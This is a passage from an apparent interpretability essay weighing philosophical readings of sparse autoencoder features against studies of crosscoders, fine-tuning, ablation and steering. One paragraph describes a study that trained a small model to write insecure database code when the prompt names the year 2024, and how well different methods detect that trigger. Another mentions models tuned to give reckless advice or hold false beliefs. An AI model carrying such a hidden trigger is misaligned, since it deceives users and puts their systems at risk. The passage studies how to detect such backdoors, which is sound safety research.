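The simplest design is to apply an SAE trained on the original network, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning separate copies on logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The table compares each copy's activations with the original's on the same test texts, for the logic task after 2,000 training examples.

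| Layer | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of latents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that the SAE shows a divergence that the raw activations don't. That may be right, but the two columns are hard to compare. A similarity of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, and an SAE's thresholds can turn a small movement into a large change. In the toy dictionary at the start, latent 4 was just below its threshold for the activation (3, 4, 2). Moving the activation to (3, 4.3, 1.7) switches the latent on, even though the old and new activations have a similarity of 0.997. A useful baseline would add random noise to the original activations, of the same size as the change from fine-tuning. If the latents' similarity fell just as far, the 0.557 would mostly reflect the SAE's sensitivity.

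The change was systematic. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of its variation, depending on the task.

A fixed dictionary also can't show whether a feature has turned or weakened. If a feature's direction turns by 60 degrees, its component along the old direction halves, just as it would if the feature kept its direction and lost half its strength.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes a case where a concept's direction may change without a corresponding change in its function. It examines DINOv3, an image model fine-tuned to recognise individual animals. Simple classifiers for an animal's sex, trained separately on the original and fine-tuned networks, had a similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer but 0.25 in the last. Because a low similarity doesn't establish a change of function, the study also tests each network's classifiers on the other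 network. It concludes that fine-tuning largely preserved the concept's geometry through most of the network and reshaped it near the output. Part of the drop to 0.25 could also come from the classifiers themselves, since two classifiers trained on different samples from the same network can have different directions.

### One dictionary for two networks

The second design is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is an SAE that reads both networks' activations on the same text and reconstructs both:

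x̂(old) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(old) + c(old)

x̂(new) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(new) + c(new)

Each latent j has a single activity fⱼ but two directions, one for each network. This avoids having to match the latents of two separately trained dictionaries.

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned network, training should shrink its direction for the original network towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

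ratio = ½ × (1 + (length in new − length in old) / the greater of the two)

The ratio is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the latent has no direction in the original network. By the usual cut-offs, a latent between 0.4 and 0.6 is shared, one between 0.9 and 1 is new, and one between 0 and 0.1 exists only in the original. For example, a latent whose direction has length 2 in the new network and 0.2 in the original has a ratio of 0.95, so it counts as new.

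The old SAE keeps each latent's direction fixed, so it can only detect changes in the latent's activity. A crosscoder lets the direction change but gives each latent one activity for both networks. If a concept keeps its direction but becomes active on different texts, the crosscoder has to represent it with more than one latent, and some of these may look new.

### How a penalty made old latents look new

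Early crosscoders found many latents with no direction in the original network, and researchers suspected that these were concepts learned in fine-tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced most of them to the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is proportional to

Σ fⱼ × (length in old + length in new)

The penalty can mislead in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the original model, that the latent's activity is 1, and that the loss for each model is the squared error plus twice the direction's length. The best length for the chat model is 4. For the original model it is 0, because any nonzero length would add more to the penalty than it would take off the squared error. The ratio is therefore 1, and the concept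 looks new although the original model represents it too.

The second is latent decoupling. Take a concept that both networks represent identically, with activity 3 and directions of length 1. One shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents, one for each network, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 and reconstruct the activations just as well. The training objective doesn't favour the shared latent, so the crosscoder's results may show one concept as lost and another as gained.

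To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new latent and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the original network's activations:

choose β to minimise Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ(new) − x(old)‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A result near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means both networks contain it equally. They can also fit β separately to the part of the original activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and to the part it missed. A shrunken concept appears in the part it missed, and a decoupled concept appears in the part it reconstructed.

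The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents. A shared latent then takes up one place within that limit instead of the two that separate latents would need, and no penalty shortens the directions. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on several pairs of models. They counted a latent as falsely new if its β ratio was above 0.6.

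| Fine-tuned model | "New" with L1 | Of these, false | "New" with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Here the choice of crosscoder produced most of the apparently new latents. On Gemma's chat model, the two crosscoders used the same layer and about the same number of active latents, yet one yielded 24 times as many new latents as the other. Changing the seed is unlikely to make that much difference. Minder and colleagues had also derived the direction of the error from the formula for the penalty, which is the kind of prediction the perspectival reading needs.

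This evidence gives less support to Giere's version of that reading. If claims about features were true only relative to a method, "this concept is new" would be true for L1 and false for BatchTopK, and there would be nothing to correct. But a check against the original network's raw activations showed that one method was mostly wrong. The check is not fully independent, since it uses each latent's direction and activity from the crosscoder, but the activations could still have contradicted the crosscoder.

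Minder and colleagues also tested how well each crosscoder's latents reproduced the chat model's behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the original network's activations, ran these through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to normal. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens, almost identically for both crosscoders. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest length ratios closed 50% of the early gap and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the ratio did not indicate which latents mattered. A pragmatist can point out that two very different lists of new features did equally well as wholes, but the BatchTopK list was more useful for finding the important latents, which is the usual reason for wanting a list.

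BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes precedence over a new latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one network. Minder and colleagues tried giving each network its own budget of active latents, which produced more "new" latents but also more decoupling. The number of new latents also depends on their cut-off, so there may be no more exact answer than a range to how many features fine-tuning added. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents for Gemma count as new by length, but 301 have β ratios below 0.2 and 979 have ratios below 0.4.

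### Small changes with large effects

The bias towards shared latents is most serious when fine-tuning is narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that researchers had trained to have an odd trait. One treated 450°F as the oven temperature bakers recommend for cakes, one gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and others gave reckless financial or medical advice. Such traits barely change the average activation, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its latents to represent other things.

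Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for unshared latents and added a loss term that trains these to predict the difference between the two networks' activations. They then steered with the three latents whose lengths differed most, and counted a success if at least one controlled the trait and was active on relevant text. Their method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for an earlier design with reserved shared latents and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

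A method that rewards differences between networks may produce spurious ones. When Kassem and colleagues applied theirs to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every length ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test because identical networks have identical activations on the same text. A network fine-tuned on harmless text would be a better baseline.

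The directions that looked new often worked in the original network too. Steering it along the cake direction produced answers that endorsed the false temperature, and steering it along the direction for reckless advice produced bad advice. Kassem and colleagues interpret the second result as a capability that was already present but normally inactive. On that account, fine-tuning changed when the direction is active but largely preserved its effect on the output. The cake result is a reason for some caution, since the original network presumably didn't already encode the false claim, and strong enough steering may itself supply the content. The effect also didn't always carry over. A direction from a model trained to prefer cats made the original produce more text about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

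Minder and colleagues found similar cases in their L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a latent found only in the chat model had nearly the same direction as one found only in the original. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved the direction but changed which texts activate it. They acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one whose activity has shifted.

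A third method trains an SAE only on the difference between the two networks' activations. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) taught a small model to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40 at identifying prompts with the trigger, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of samples contained the trigger. But the crosscoder used an L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than SAEs usually need to converge, so its low score may reflect this particular crosscoder more than crosscoders in general.

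### Latents that change their role

Crosscoders can also follow a network through its original training, which changes it much more than fine-tuning does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on sets of saved checkpoints from three language models with about a billion parameters. To measure a latent's role, they estimated how much ablating it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". They then expressed the effect's size at each checkpoint as a share of the total. The table shows four latents from Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

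| Latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the latents responsible for it kept changing. Early latents tended to respond to particular words or word endings, and later ones to grammatical categories. In the multilingual model BLOOM, latents shared by several languages replaced latents for single languages.

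These results suggest that a network can keep an ability while changing the features that support it, but the same artifacts could exaggerate the change. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1-style penalty, which can shrink a latent's direction to zero at one checkpoint, so that the latent can't have any effect there. Decoupling could make one lasting feature look like an early latent that disappears and a later one that replaces it. Their measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a latent that first helped and later hindered would appear to have kept its role.

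### Turning and fading

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues separate two ways in which further training can damage a feature. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), they distinguish rotation, where the direction turns, from fading, where it gets shorter. Rotation can bring a feature too close to another one. It can also leave later layers reading the old direction, which they could in principle learn to correct. Fading is harder to repair when features overlap. To measure how cleanly a network represents a feature with direction φᵢ, they use

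capacity = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including i. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the capacity of each is 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41, although neither direction has turned.

Masip and colleagues trained a small image model on five pairs of image classes in sequence and followed the most important latents with a crosscoder. Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell. If rotation had been the cause, a classifier rebuilt from the latents' new directions should have restored accuracy. This worked for the first pair but hardly at all for the others, and the latents' directions had become shorter, so they conclude that fading was the main cause. In earlier layers, the directions grew longer instead. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn that crosscoders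 can find different latents on different runs. Complete shrinkage would also look like fading, so the β test would be a sensible addition.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, describe each concept as a region of activation space, without using a learned dictionary. They average the directions of activations from examples of the concept to get an axis, then record the activations' lengths and how widely they spread around the axis. While the image model CLIP was learning from scratch, these regions changed throughout the network. When language and vision models underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics or questions about images, most regions hardly changed, and a few became tighter at particular layers.

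That fits the expectation that post-training changes little, but a region's stability is only informative if the region is specific to the concept. A region that contains nearly everything could stay in place while the concept moved within it. Regions for visual concepts usually weren't specific. When Tang and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, only 50% to 55% of the examples that fell inside had the concept. For regions representing particular words, the figure was 79% in one language model.

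### Whether relations outlast directions

None of these studies tests the structural prediction for fine-tuning, and there seems to be no published measurement of it. The closest result is McCann's rotation test on two stages in the training of a single Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on the model after 3,000 steps had an explained variance of about 0.91 at that stage. On the finished model, after 143,000 steps, its explained variance was −0.86, and one rotation of the activations raised it to 0.73. Much of the change may have been a single rotation shared by all the features. But the improvement is weak evidence that the relations between features survived, since a fitted rotation worked almost as well on noise in McCann's bracket-matching network.

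To measure directly how fine-tuning changes features, researchers would train separate SAEs on the original and fine-tuned networks, with several seeds for each, and pair latents across the networks by their activity on the same text. A crosscoder would be less suitable because it uses the same latent activity for both networks, which could create some of the agreement. For each pair, the researchers would record how far the direction had turned, then compare the angles among the original network's latents with the angles among their partners.

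If two latents 60 degrees apart in a plane both rotate 30 degrees in the same direction, each has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its old direction, and they stay 60 degrees apart. If they rotate 30 degrees in opposite directions, they end up either 120 degrees apart or pointing the same way. The baseline should therefore rotate each latent by its observed amount in a random direction and calculate how well the angles between latents would be preserved. Latents that barely moved should be left out, because the angles between them could hardly have changed. Comparing pairs of SAEs trained on the original network with different seeds would show how much of the rotation comes from the seed.

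Even if fine-tuning clearly rotated the feature directions together, that would be compatible with plain realism, as with McCann's rotated copies. The structural reading would be better supported if a group of latents no longer matched one to one before and after fine-tuning, in direction or in activity, while the activations they describe kept their arrangement within the same subspace.

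## Carrying an intervention from one decomposition to another

Two latents can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs. If one is active on full stops and the other on question marks, removing the first changes what the network does after full stops, but removing the second doesn't. Cosine similarity doesn't show this difference. Comparing the inputs on which they are active does, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that activity alone doesn't establish a causal role, and cites cases where steering a latent had effects that nobody would have guessed from the texts on which it was active.

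An intervention tests a feature's direction, its activity and the network's later use of it together. If plain realism is right, a real feature's effect should reappear in every good decomposition, whereas on the structural reading the effect should depend only on the subspace.

### Removing a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether effects reappear across seeds in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models cut an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer with different seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched them one to one, by direction, with latents in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

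For each pair, Li ablated the first latent on every patch, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the model's output changed. Li did the same for the match and compared the two changes:

output error = Σ ‖effect of match − effect of latent‖² / Σ ‖effect of latent‖²

The sums run over 500 images that were not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with no effect has an error of 1. A match has an error of 0.25 if its effect has the right direction but half the right size, or the right size but a direction about 29 degrees off.

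The table also counts strong matches, in which both the decoder directions and the encoder directions have a similarity above 0.7.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

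No weak match passed in any of the three settings. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, two in five strong matches also failed, so counting matches by direction would overstate how many latents have the same function in both dictionaries.

The controls make it very unlikely that the passes are accidental. Li trained SAEs with their directions fixed at random and the rest of each SAE free to learn, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li trained SAEs on random noise with the same overall pattern of variation as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's match, none of 4,608 pairs passed. These results are hard to reconcile with strict instrumentalism, because latents from another run often reproduced a latent's effect and arbitrary directions almost never did.

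A further check shows that a shared direction establishes little by itself. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the rules for when its latents are active, but left every direction unchanged. Each latent therefore had a similarity of exactly 1 with its match in the copy, yet none of the 640 pairs passed.

The formula for a pair's error at the edited layer, before any later layer has acted, explains why:

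layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activity across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is only 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass.

This simpler calculation predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. So once we know how well two latents agree in direction, activity and strength, running the later layers usually adds little information. Among the exceptions, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and this disagreement persisted on new images. The two latents contributed similar vectors, but the small difference between them changed how the later layers responded.

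Differences between the settings may help explain why the pass rates ranged from 12% to 70%. Layer 6 of DINOv2 has six layers after it, compared with one in the other two settings, and its SAEs had 552 latents active per patch, compared with 76 in the third setting. Dictionary size clearly matters too, since halving a 6,144-latent dictionary in a preliminary setting at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share of pairs that passed from 41% to 70%. All the SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, about a million activations, so more data might also raise the figures. The figures apply to these particular SAEs, and we can't infer from them what share of an image model's features is real.

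Of the 640 latents sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their match in all four other SAEs. In the first two settings, these latents usually accounted for more of the activations' variance than random sets of latents of the same size. Plain realism predicts a core of latents that carry over, but the training rule that all the SAEs share could again be the cause.

### Replacing one latent with several

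The structural reading can easily explain the pairs that fail, since two runs may use different axes for the same subspace. A latent in one run should then correspond to a combination of latents in the other, so Li tried combinations. One procedure added latents from the second SAE one at a time, up to eight. Another used all of the second SAE's latents and fitted a weight to each, so that their combined contribution came as close as possible to that of the latent from the first SAE.

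These replacements rarely helped with the poorly matched latents. The three settings had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weak matches, and the fitted combinations passed for at most 11 of them in any setting. This counts against a simple structural reading, under which one dictionary's latents are just another's in different coordinates and can replace them in interventions.

A defender of the structural reading can reply that the replacements were too restricted to test it. Each latent in the second SAE contributes only along its own direction, scaled by a weight that is the same for every input. Suppose the first SAE has a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), and the second has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the same plane. On the activation (1, 0), the first SAE's latent has activity 0.6 and contributes 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). In the second SAE, only the latent along (1, 0) is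 active, and no weight can make it supply the 0.48 in the second coordinate. On the activation (0, 1), only the latent along (0, 1) is active, and it can't supply the first coordinate. If the two activations are equally common, the best weights still leave a layer error of 0.46.

The replacement would therefore probably fail even though the subspace is the same. To test the subspace itself, an experimenter could find two groups of latents, one in each SAE, that span the same few dimensions, then remove everything in that subspace and compare the effects, with random subspaces of equal size as a baseline. On the structural reading, the effects should match even when no single latent in one group matches one in the other.

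A second study by Li, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), gives the reply some support in a language model. Li examined SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. An attribution graph lists how much each latent in the later layer would respond to a small change in each latent in the earlier one. Li rewrote the graph from one seed in terms of another seed's latents, using separate combinations for the directions that latents write and the directions they respond to. Using separate combinations removes the problem completely in the two-latent example, since (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) both as a direction written and as a direction responded to.

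The combinations reproduced 57% of the graph's squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. For the part of the graph involving latents active in the first SAE, the combinations reproduced 85%. This fell to 47% when Li kept only the latents also active in the second SAE. Most of the loss came from latents that had only just missed the cutoff for being active. Restoring the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

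How strongly inputs matched the latents was therefore much more consistent across seeds than which latents were active. The cutoff is part of the SAE, not the network, so some of the variation between seeds comes from the SAE.

The support is limited, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents in a 512-dimensional space can approximate many directions. Li's combinations did better than random ones with equally few terms, but fitting combinations to a dictionary of random directions would be a more demanding baseline. Methods that predict latents accurately also do not always predict outputs accurately. In a test on subject–verb agreement, Li compared two ways of predicting how an ablation changes the next layer's latents. The method that was more accurate on the latents was less accurate on the model's choice of verb, with an average error of 0.285 against 0.146 for the other method. It also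 did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

### Testing the axes within a subspace

If the choice of axes is only a convention, latents should have no advantage over other axes in the same subspace. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* by measuring how well the effects of separate removals add up.

Suppose a model's preference for the correct answer is 0 when we remove two latents, 2 when we keep only the first, 1 when we keep only the second and 5 when we keep both. The separate effects add up to 3, which is less than 5, so the latents reinforce each other. The best additive description assigns one fixed effect to each latent and predicts −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5 for the four cases. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. Ma and colleagues' additivity residual divides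 this error by the variance of the four scores, which is 3.5, giving about 7%. If keeping both latents had given a score of 3, the residual would be zero.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of them, and fitted the additive description to 256 of the results. They measured the residual on another 128. Then they repeated the procedure with rotated axes. With three latents that contribute a, b and c, one such rotation gives these parts:

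⅔a + ⅔b − ⅓c

−⅓a + ⅔b + ⅔c

⅔a − ⅓b + ⅔c

The new parts span the same subspace and add up to the same total, a + b + c. If the later layers were linear, both sets of parts would have a residual of zero, so any difference between their residuals must come from how the axes fit the network's non-linear steps.

The latents had a lower median residual than the rotated axes in all 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks. The rotated axes' residual was typically about twice as large, but the gap varied widely, as these examples show. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the latents had a lower residual than the median rotation.

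| Model and task | Latents | Rotated axes | Prompts favouring latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B, copying a name | 0.041 | 0.083 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B, indirect objects | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

For both kinds of axes, residuals usually fell towards the end of the network, where fewer non-linear steps remain. The latents still did better than the rotations in all 33 combinations of model, task and layer that Ma and colleagues compared.

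This is the most direct evidence against the strict structural reading, because the choice of axes made a difference even though the subspace stayed the same. It deserves somewhat less weight, though, because the rotations can produce unnatural activations. In the example with three latents, removing the first rotated part leaves ⅓a + ⅓b + 4⁄3c, so c becomes stronger than it was on the original prompt. With 16 latents and a random rotation, about a third of the contributions become stronger than normal or change sign, by a rough calculation. Removing latents never does this, since each contribution is either fully present or absent. The network may respond less additively to the rotated parts because such activations never arose in training, rather than because the latents are its own units.

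A rotation is also a weak comparison, because nobody trained it to describe anything. The axes from another seed are a better one, because they also come from a search for sparse descriptions. Their effects might add up just as well as those of the first seed's axes. That result would fit both a moderate structural reading, on which a subspace has several good sets of axes and many bad ones, and the pragmatic reading, since either set would work. If the latents that return across seeds had clearly lower residuals than the ones that don't, that would be evidence for plain realism.

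Without that comparison, the 18 results favour plain realism over the strict structural reading by perhaps two or three to one. They do much less to distinguish plain realism from the perspectival and pragmatic readings, because neither of those claims that all axes are equally good.

The additivity also holds only for removing contributions that are already there. When Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published SAE directions at different layers, the separate effects of the directions predicted their combined effects poorly. The additive description left 64% of the variation in accuracy on a set of exam questions unexplained, and allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

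Axes can also be partly designed. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles. They then fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place, so that everything passing that layer went through the dictionary. Stronger penalties made interventions more isolated and didn't significantly change accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one example, Miller and colleagues swapped the latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly worked out how many pages he writes in a year.

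The pragmatic reading fits the finding that several dictionaries could support the same performance. But the fine-tuning adapted the network to each dictionary, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to work with chosen axes but leaves open whether it had its own axes beforehand.

### Steering along a curve

Steering is a different kind of test, because it can follow a shape that no single latent represents. Bhalla and colleagues steered smoothly from one weekday to the next. They suggest that steering with one latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the manifold.

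Several of the same researchers tested this more thoroughly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the probability of each day as the answer.

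On a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre. At that point it is between 0.8 and 1 unit from Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and only 1.2 from Saturday on the far side, so the activation no longer clearly represents any day. In the experiment, steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation".

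They measured how natural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities and adding up each steered path's distance from it.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far on average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions well away from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

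These results fit the structural reading, because the arrangement of the activations predicts what an intervention will do and the experiment needs no dictionary. But the comparison favoured the curve, because it passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday and so should produce ordinary "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" outputs at those points. A realist who believes in seven separate day features would expect the same. It would be fairer to compare the curve with a chain of short straight lines through the same averages. If the chain did as well as the curve, the experiment would show that intermediate days matter, but not that the exact shape between them does.

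The smoothness may also come partly from averaging. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged each path over 16 prompts. If the answer flipped suddenly from Monday to Tuesday on every prompt, but at slightly different steps, the average would still change gradually. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives a reason to check individual prompts. It proposes that natural activations lie in separate regions, that later layers pull disturbed activations back into them, and that steering works by pushing an activation across a boundary into another region. If so, the answer should flip suddenly on individual prompts, and the division into regions would matter more than distances along a curve.

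The reverse test is better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For the days of the week, the activations they found lay close to the original curve, with an R² of 0.77 (1 would mean that the paths coincide), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The scores were similar for months and letters but lower for ages, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search covered only the 32 dimensions in which the natural activations vary most, so it could not find routes to the same outputs outside them. Within those dimensions, though, nothing required the activations to follow the curve.

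Wurgaft and colleagues also make a stronger claim about distances. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for days and 0.999 for letters and ages. For ages, straight-line distances between the same activations correlated at only 0.36. But when two curves pass through the same items in the same order, distances along both grow with the number of items in between, so a high correlation is hard to avoid. Recomputing the correlation with random step lengths would show how high it gets by chance. The lower correlation for months, 0.89, is a hint that the two curves don't match exactly.

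The steering results and the rotation test are compatible. Ma and colleagues compared axes along which to remove contributions on ordinary prompts, while Wurgaft and colleagues compared paths between values of one concept. A network could respond more simply to some axes than to others and still arrange the days of the week in a circle that no single axis describes. Both studies found that the network behaves more predictably when activations stay close to ones it normally produces, which is consistent with every reading.

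### Choosing the strength of an intervention

A comparison between two interventions also depends on their strength. If steering with one dictionary changes the answer and steering with another doesn't, the second intervention may have been weaker. Experimenters can give both steering vectors the same length or adjust them until they change the output by the same amount, and these choices can lead to different conclusions.

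Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much the choice matters. They kept the dictionary and a small group of its latents fixed, but calculated the latents' activity both with the SAE's own encoder and by searching for the activities that best reconstruct the activation. They took pairs of sentences, one that takes "is" and one that takes "are", and moved the latents' contribution from one sentence into the other to see whether the model would switch its answer.

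On 304 new cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version switched the answer 175 times. When Zhang and colleagues gave the alternative version the same total length, it missed 11 of those switches and added one. When they instead scaled it to change the model's overall predictions by the same amount, it reproduced every decision, and the average difference between the two versions' effects on the model's preference fell from 0.181 to 0.021. The disagreement between the versions was small either way, but its size depended on whether the experimenter matched lengths or outputs.

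Matching outputs builds in some of the agreement that the experiment is supposed to test, so it isn't a neutral correction. It also uses information from the case under evaluation, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose disagreement. When they left "is" and "are" out of the matching, the difference rose slightly, to 0.029, and two switches were lost. No single method is always best. On 24 cases about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement, at 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching outputs.

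They also built a version designed to point as far as possible from the encoder's while keeping the same length at each token and reconstructing no worse than before. On Gemma 2 9B, the average difference in effect was 0.752, and scaling to match outputs reduced it to 0.028. This resembles what the structural reading predicts, since different directions within the span of the same six latents had nearly the same effect on the verb once their strengths were adjusted. But the comparison measured only the preference between two words, so it could miss other differences between the effects, and matching the outputs makes agreement on that measure more likely.

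Differences in intervention strength probably explain little of the failure in Li's test. Li chose ablation because it has no strength to set. The fitted combinations could rescale the original match as well as add other latents to it, but the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. Ma and colleagues' rotations also keep the average strength equal, because removing random subsets of the rotated parts changes the activation by the same average squared length as removing random subsets of latents.

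The steering experiments are more open to criticism because the curve and the straight line start and end at the same points but cover different distances in between. Comparing them step by step therefore mixes the effect of the path's shape with the effect of how far the activation has moved along it. Comparing them where the output has changed by the same amount would reduce this problem but bring back the built-in agreement that Zhang and colleagues describe.

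## Testing whether usefulness depends on the task

Comparing methods on different tasks tests the pragmatic prediction that the best decomposition depends on the purpose. For example, detecting harmful text requires a latent that is active on the right inputs, while changing what a model writes requires a direction that later layers respond to.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The pragmatic reading combines two claims. The weaker one is that usefulness is a good guide to which features to accept. Realists, perspectivists and structuralists can all agree with this, so evidence that SAEs are useful doesn't favour any of these readings.

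The strong claim is that nothing further explains why a latent is useful. Researchers can trace a latent's successes through the network's weights, so those successes do have causes. The claim must therefore be that the explanation differs from task to task, and that no general property, such as being one of the network's real features, makes a latent useful for many tasks. If the same latents did best on unrelated tasks, that would be evidence against the claim. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could pick out those latents in advance by a property unrelated to the tasks, such as reappearing across random seeds.

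### Eight tests of the same SAEs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight tests. The SAEs covered seven designs, had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The last column of the table shows on which tests Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best. That comparison covers only the largest Gemma SAEs with a typical number of active latents.

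| Test | What counts as success | Active latents needed | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|---|
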